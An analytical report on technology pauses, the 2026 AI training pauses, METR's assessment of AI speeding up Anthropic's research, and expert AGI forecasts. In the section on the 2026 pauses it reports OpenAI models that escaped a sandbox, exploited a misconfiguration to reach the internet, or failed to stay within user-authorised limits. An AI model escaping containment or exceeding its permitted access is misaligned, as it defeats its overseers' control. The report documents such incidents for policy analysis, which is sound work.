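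In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. No laboratory is known to have defied the request, although it had no legal force. Few laboratories could do such work, their leaders knew one another, and an accident would have harmed their own staff first.

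The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, and replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made such rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them as the danger proved smaller than many had feared. The moratorium gave scientists time to write rules, but it is weak evidence that they would accept an indefinite ban.

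Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted nearly 30 years. After Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, dozens of countries outlawed cloning people. The United States has no nationwide ban, although some states have their own. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby, even though researchers in China announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Laws and the risk of professional disgrace deter scientists, but so does the lack of reward. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and infertile couples have better options.

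One scientist can break a norm that the rest of the field follows. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of human embryos that became twin girls, against a broad scientific consensus. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His breach did not lead many others to do the same, so the norm has mostly held.

Nuclear power partly stalled and was partly stopped. US utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, many because costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. Some of these cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, after which regulators tightened the rules. In other countries, voters or parliaments chose to end nuclear power. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three in 2023. However, France kept building reactors through the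 1980s, and China is building them now.

Competition is also a reason to restart a stalled technology. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* describes a law signed in early December 2026 that revises the licensing of nuclear projects and should make data centres easier to build. At the signing, Trump complained that China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years and the United States only one.

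### The AI pauses of 2026

AI companies began to halt some of their own work in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run was on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk training environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards.

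In September another OpenAI research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly reached the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and restarted on 1 October without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. In late September it also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at staying within the limits users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

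Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company is also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

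The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Measure | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause in frontier training | August | Over |
| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training environments | August | Over after several weeks |
| OpenAI's halt to training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | Over since 1 October, with internet access barred |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Superseded by GPT-6.2 Astra |
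| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | November | In force until January at the earliest |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases of new advanced models | November | In force, with no end date reported |

Even the measures still in force are partial. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that customers can still use all of Anthropic's current models. Smaller research projects also continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), although Amodei says he will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

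A pause in releases is also very different from a pause in training. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) describes debates at both companies over whether to keep future frontier models in the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones. If companies withheld their best models but kept training, progress could continue at full speed while every public benchmark stayed flat, and outsiders might mistake this for a stall.

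### What pacing would change

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he proposed five principles for US legislation, including powers for regulators to block training runs they consider too dangerous.

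The proposed speed limits are the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports Amodei's suggestion that legislation could require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

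Such a wait sets a minimum time between generations, so growth could still be fast but could not become a singularity. Even if AI cut the time for all other work to zero, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds of improvement a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. However, companies could get around the rule by seeking gains from models just short of the frontier.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, the company could lose six weeks completely and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 21 months.

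OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He would base these limits partly on pretraining loss, the measure behind the perplexity figures that OpenAI has disclosed. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool but notes that it is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit and still make its systems much more capable.

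No government currently enforces any of these pauses, and the US government opposes a slowdown. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump rejected one in September, two days after Amodei's first essay, and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. His administration has also opposed much milder measures. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a White House letter helped defeat a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The administration did get leading companies to promise to police themselves. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, but it has not become law.

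### Whether competition rules out a lasting halt

Vinge argued in 1993 that banning a technology merely ensures that someone else develops it first. Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The history of AI gives this argument some support, since Japan's programme helped end the first AI winter in Britain and America.

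The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet government secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The United States still did not restart its programme. A country can evidently forgo a weapon for decades while its main rival cheats, at least if it doesn't know how much the rival is cheating or thinks its other weapons are enough.

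Cloning shows that countries can hold back from a technology even when they compete, but it is an easy case because a country gains almost nothing by going first. Recombinant DNA offered large rewards, and the full moratorium on it ended within a year. Among these cases, restraint lasted longest where the forbidden work was unattractive or had a good substitute, and neither is true of AI. But as in the biology of 1974, only a few organisations can work at the frontier of AI, and large data centres are much harder to hide than a laboratory bench.

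How long one side can stop also depends on its lead. Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, and the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can thus delay for six weeks without falling behind, and all US companies together might be able to delay for several months, but a five-year halt would need China's agreement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz believes that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. This is a fair request, because the danger of stopping alone is not a reason to oppose a joint pause.

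Commercial pressure against delaying a release seems weaker than one might expect, at least when the delay is a few weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its six-week delay. Investors may have seen the delay as a sign of careful management, or they may have doubted that the company would lose many customers in that time. Neither explanation would apply to a company that stopped for two years while its rivals kept releasing better models.

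Competition is therefore a strong argument against one company or country halting for long, but a weak argument against short or coordinated pauses. A lasting halt would need inspections, which the biological weapons treaty lacked. It would also need governments to want it, and as of December 2026 the US government does not.

### Problems with the analogies

People remember Concorde and Apollo because they ended dramatically. They rarely think of technologies that slowed for five years and then recovered, so a list of famous stalls makes stalls look longer than they usually are. Lists of successful moratoria are biased too, because a moratorium that someone broke in secret may still look like a success. These cases are not a random sample of advanced technologies, so two stalls among six cases, for example, would not mean that AI has a one in three chance of stalling.

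Whether a technology seems to have stalled also depends on how it is defined. Airliner speeds have stalled for over 60 years, but fares kept falling for most of that time. AI in the 1980s looks like a failure if judged by expert systems, although the decade's work on neural networks looks like the start of a success.

AI also differs from all these technologies in that it might contribute to its own development. Concorde could not design a cheaper version of itself, and successful Saturn V rockets did not make a shortage of engineers or money at NASA easier to solve. If AI systems can do a growing share of AI research, they may help to reduce high costs and remove other obstacles to their progress. They would be much less help against a law or a lack of electricity.

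## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

By the second half of 2026, AI systems were doing enough of the work at the leading AI companies for outsiders to try to measure the effect. The most detailed attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. This speedup is consistent with both the early part of an intelligence explosion and a one-off gain that soon fades.

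### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to assess whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they could see internal data that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of merged code and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

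METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its staff had not expected a large acceleration, and Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These expectations make it less likely that confirmation bias explains METR's result.

The scores of unreleased models were especially useful because they make a lasting change in the pace of improvement look more plausible than a single jump. Someone who looks only at public releases could argue that Anthropic's models made one big jump with Claude Mythos, in spring 2026, and otherwise improved at the old rate. METR could add newer models that only employees had used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* mentions three of them, which finished training between July and October.

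### How firm the doubling is

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so the company made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Other ways of analysing the data give quite different results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
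|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model, with fewer unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says the first two rows differ because it had data on newer models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports the figure of 1.4.

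The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index, which matter at least as much. An index of this kind infers a model's ability from the tasks it solves, so how much a model has improved when it starts to solve the hardest tasks depends on how much harder they are than the rest. Nobody can observe that difference directly, so the index has to assume it. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well, which makes 1.9 one reasonable estimate among several.

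The comparison also depends on how fast Anthropic was progressing before. METR acknowledges that the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later change. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, likewise thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. A trailing company can copy methods that others have shown to work, which gets harder once it leads. If he is right, the frontier of AI as a whole has accelerated less than Anthropic has, and the lower figure of 1.4 would be a better guide to it.

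The index could also be too low. METR mentions that gains in AECI have sometimes understated gains in real use, and that there are signs some growth rates have risen further in recent months. After weighing all this, most of the METR staff on the project settled on "around twice", but this estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Some acceleration at Anthropic is very likely, but its size is much less certain.

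### How much of it came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It subjectively estimates that AI accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the increase over the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share.

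The interviews suggest how AI could have had such an effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more ideas. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, and that systems working autonomously still contribute less. There are some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

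The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, by contrast, attribute much of the recent acceleration in AI to increased spending and other inputs. As Naam notes, their analysis does not establish how much AI itself contributed. Their analysis is also compatible with METR's finding, since METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and companies also spend money on staff, experiments and data.

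METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current assessment. Another year of progress would be consistent with Epoch AI's estimates, which put the first physical limits in late 2028 or 2029.

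### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's full report, which was about 100 pages long. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and which conclusions depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and much of the reasoning about AI's share. METR admits that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

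Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing such details could speed up AI research. It applies less well to figures such as total headcount or the share of compute that goes to AI agents, which would help economists more than competitors. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

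Anthropic's earlier disclosures are a reason to want outside checks. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's own indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the public version to have understated the acceleration overall.

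Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) explains that overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI must plausibly be the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR measures its doubling against an average from March 2024 to October 2025, and if that period was unusually slow, the threshold is higher than twice METR's baseline.

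In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the main assessment, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Why a twelvefold gain in productivity can mean a doubling of progress

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. These numbers and METR's doubling measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

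A project might need ten days of a researcher's work and then ten days of computer time for an experiment. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as fast, the first part takes less than a day, but the experiment still takes ten. The project shrinks from 20 days to just under 11, so the research goes about 1.8 times as fast.

Cotra works backwards, from a doubling of progress to the gain in labour that it would require:

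1. *From capability to software.* A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the quality of its algorithms. Compute kept growing at about the old rate, so algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast. If they used to account for half of all progress, for example, their pace has to triple. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
2. *From software to labour.* Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and compute stays fixed, research effort rises with the square root of labour. Labour then has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9.
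3. *From a brief doubling to a sustained one.* Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To maintain the higher pace, labour has to increase further, to perhaps ten times what people alone would provide.

Her result is close to the 12 in the polls, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the second step depends heavily on an assumed weight. Tripling research effort would take 5 times as much labour if labour counted for two-thirds of the effort instead of half, and 27 times as much if it counted for one-third. Many different poll results would therefore have matched some version of the calculation.

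METR gives the poll answers very little weight because employees put so little effort into them, voting by adding emoji reactions to messages. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Counts of code also suggest that AI speeds up research, but they have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must still have at least doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his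 conclusion.

Even an accurate figure of 12 would not reveal how much further AI could speed up research. That depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, as these cases with equal weights and a fixed amount of compute show:

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 12 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.5 times | 5 times |
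| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.5 times | No ceiling |

All three results are near the factor of 2 to 3 that Cotra's first step requires, and the data are too uncertain to choose between them. In the first case, Anthropic has already gained almost everything it can gain from extra AI labour, while in the last, the acceleration may have only begun.

### Experiments with programmers

Controlled experiments measure productivity better than opinion polls, but AI changes faster than researchers can run such experiments. The best-known is METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. According to IBM's article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか*, each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Most chose the coding tool Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5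 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected to work 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster. The slowdown is little guide to the effect of 2026 tools, but the programmers' error is still relevant because it shows that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI is helping them. Employees would find it hard to mistake a true 12-fold gain for a loss, but they could easily confuse a 4-fold gain with a 12-fold one.

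METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that AI now speeds programmers up. METR also found that its method had become less reliable. A trial like this works only if people are willing to do some of their tasks without AI. If they leave out the tasks on which AI helps most, the measured gain is too small.

Programming is only part of research, and AI may be much better at running experiments than at deciding which ones are worthwhile. If judgement remains the scarce skill, companies will run many more experiments and then have to wait for someone to understand the results.

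### What the companies report about AI-led research

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

If Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and gave no help with the rest, research overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, most of the speedup would therefore have to come from AI's help with research that people still lead, as METR's interviews also suggest.

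Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, projects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. Mowshowitz quotes him as adding that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. This projection assumes that later tasks are no harder to automate than earlier ones. Companies have good reason to automate the easiest tasks first, so the last quarter could take far longer than the first.

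OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

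### Naam's case that real work lags behind the benchmarks

Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. By his calculation, AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The 16-minute figure is his own and is higher than OpenAI's because he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools.

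Naam compares these numbers with time horizons he derives from benchmark scores, using the rule that every five ECI points double the 80 per cent time horizon. The benchmark-based horizon is roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long, and roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times too long. The forecast scenario *AI 2027* overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can complete by more than 100 times.

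Part of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this, and even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark-based figures three to four times too long. The remaining difference is plausible because benchmarks need clear instructions and automatic grading, while everyday research is often vague.

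AI with a short time horizon at 80 per cent can still save researchers considerable time. For example, an agent might succeed only half the time on tasks that take a researcher four hours. If instructing the agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes, the researcher will spend an average of two and a half hours per task, including the tasks the researcher has to do after the agent fails. The agent makes the researcher 1.6 times as fast, even though it is far too unreliable to count as capable of the task by Naam's standard. METR's doubling came mainly from this sort of assistance, so Naam's figures do not contradict it.

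Naam's claim about growth is more important. He points out that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. If the time horizon on real tasks doubled every six months, the gap would close in three and a half years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening. Google has published data for only one period, which is too little to show a trend.

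Growth may look slow because researchers give agents harder and less clearly defined tasks as the agents improve. The success rate at a given task length could then stay flat even though the agents are getting better. Five months is also a short period. OpenAI could rule out the effect of changing tasks by regularly running new models on the same set of old tasks.

Naam says little about Anthropic because it has not published comparable data, and he calls its redactions irresponsible. The two bodies of evidence therefore come from different companies and different kinds of task. It is quite possible that OpenAI's agents struggle with everyday work while Anthropic's research has doubled its pace, but this would be much easier to believe if each company published both measures.

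### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

The acceleration could compound, because better AI speeds up researchers more, and they then improve it sooner. Cotra argues that if this happens, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the word "compounds". Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at its old pace. Here are some ways in which the following year could go:

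| What happens to the pace after October 2026 | Progress by October 2027, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| It falls back to the old level | 1 |
| It stays at twice the old level | 2 |
| It rises to 3 times the old level, then 4 times, with a step after every two years' worth of progress | 3.3 |
| It doubles to 4 times the old level, then 8 times, with a step after every two years' worth of progress | Infinite on paper |

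In the last case, as in Solomonoff's model, each step takes half as long as the one before, starting with six months. All four continuations start from the same measured doubling, so an observer cannot choose between them from that measurement alone. The observer would also have to know how the pace changes as AI improves.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The think tank IFP similarly finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but is less sure how much acceleration would follow.

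Davidson reaches his view by examining each link in the feedback loop. He now considers the first link, from better AI to more research labour, much stronger because AI has added much more labour than he expected. A shortage of compute could weaken the second link, from labour to total research effort. But Anthropic achieved its speed-up without faster growth in compute, which he takes as evidence against the strictest bottleneck theories, under which extra labour should have made little difference.

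Compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson has always found more plausible than an early one. Progress may also depend on algorithms that work only at ever larger scales. He thinks the last link, from research effort to better AI, is only a little stronger, because some recent progress came from new opportunities in reinforcement learning. He concludes that it "still could go either way".

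This reading is more careful than Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive. Davidson adds that even without further acceleration, full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts society could cope with that.

A doubling in the pace of progress could also fade because ideas get harder to find. If AI made researchers 12 times as productive and that gain then stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards its old pace. Anthropic would still be ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but its lead would grow more slowly.

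### Results that would point to a stall

A return to the old pace would be evidence against an intelligence explosion but not evidence of a stall, since models would still be improving. To indicate a stall, AECI would have to level off on new and harder tasks while Anthropic kept adding staff and compute. The company has postponed its next pretraining run until January at the earliest, so a flat score this winter could reflect only that delay.

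The most informative early sign would be a growing gap between how much AI helps individual researchers and how fast the models improve. If the gain in labour doubles again, from 12 times to 24, research effort should rise by 41 per cent with σ at 1, by 17 per cent with σ at 0.7, and by only 4 per cent with σ at 0.5. If employees become far more productive and progress barely speeds up, compute or some other input has probably become the bottleneck. METR would need a better measure of productivity than emoji votes to use this test.

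Flat results on a fixed set of real research tasks would be another bad sign for AI progress, especially if benchmark scores kept rising. That combination would suggest that companies were training models to do well on tasks that computers can grade, and that this did little to help the research that produces the next model. Naam's figures for June to October are a first hint of this pattern, but he reports that growth continued, though more slowly than forecast.

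Outsiders may find it harder to look for these signs while Anthropic pauses general releases, because METR needed scores from unreleased models to tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump.

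## Expert surveys and forecasts

The OECD does not assign probabilities to its scenarios, but several organisations have asked experts for estimates. The clearest figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median expert leaves a 20 per cent chance that this century will end without human-level AI. Other surveys imply chances as high as nearly half, largely because their questions differ.

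### A median of 2050, with a condition attached

The Institute regularly surveys the same large group of people about AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The Institute also surveys superforecasters, who earned that title by making unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

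The latest figures on human-level AI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), date from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert estimated an 80 per cent probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

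Panellists then estimated when AGI would arrive, assuming it comes before 2100. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median of 2047.

Multiplying by the 80 per cent gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. This implies that the median expert thinks AGI is as likely as not by about 2057, rather than by 2050. The estimate is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

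The remaining 20 per cent covers every reason AGI might be absent, including a stall, a ban, a collapse and an arrival in 2101, as well as a future in which AGI exists but most of the panel disputes it. Questions about what a panel will think are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after critics found an error of this sort, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

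AGI as the Institute defines it could also arrive without a singularity as Vinge defines it. The panel's question closest to Vinge's idea used a ten-point scale of technological impact, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave AI an 11 per cent chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 per cent. Both groups therefore thought it very likely that AI would not cause a change that large by 2040, but the question did not cover later years.

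### Fifty-six years between two wordings

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. One question asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

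In answer to another question, researchers gave 2098 as the date for the automation of every occupation, leaving nearly a 50 per cent chance that it would not be possible this century. The two answers are hard to reconcile, since an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do every job. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

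The later date is also very unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that it moved 48 years closer, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. AI progress between the surveys can hardly justify such a large change, and many respondents had probably never thought about the question before. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two wordings and showing the full range of individual answers. Combining them seems sensible if both are imperfect ways to ask about the same event, but averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't produce a considered opinion.

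In both 2023 questions, respondents had to assume that science continues without disruption. Their answers therefore exclude collapse, so an estimate of the total probability of a century without human-level AI also has to include the chance of a catastrophe.

### How many people answer "never"

Few researchers predict that human-level AI will never come. Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that four of them (3.9 per cent) considered AGI impossible, while 22.3 per cent thought it already existed. The poll defined AGI more loosely than the Institute does, requiring only the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

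A question that allows only one answer hides doubt, however. Someone who gives AGI a 70 per cent chance of arriving within ten years and a 30 per cent chance of never arriving will tick "within ten years". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 that avoided this problem by asking for the years in which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The median answers for machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Only about 4 per cent of respondents answered "never" for the 50 per cent level, but about one in six did so for the 90 per cent level. Answering "never" for the 90 per cent level means only that the respondent saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would never arrive.

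### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two long-running questions about general AI. In the site's July 2026 list of questions, the median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each with more than 1,700 forecasters. The weaker version requires one system to pass several tests, such as a conversation test and an old video game. The stronger version adds a robotic task, assembling a model car. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, objects that the robotic task could delay a positive result until after AI can do most remote work, and that a system could meet the definition without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights. It adds that Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

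The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the small group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reports that all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

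The medians in these forecasts differ by about seventy years:

| Milestone | Who gave the forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can replace all human AI researchers | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users, July 2026 | 2028 |
| First general AI system, including a robotic task | Metaculus users, July 2026 | 2032 |
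| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Most of the expert panel agrees that AGI exists | Experts, April to May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Every occupation can be automated | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

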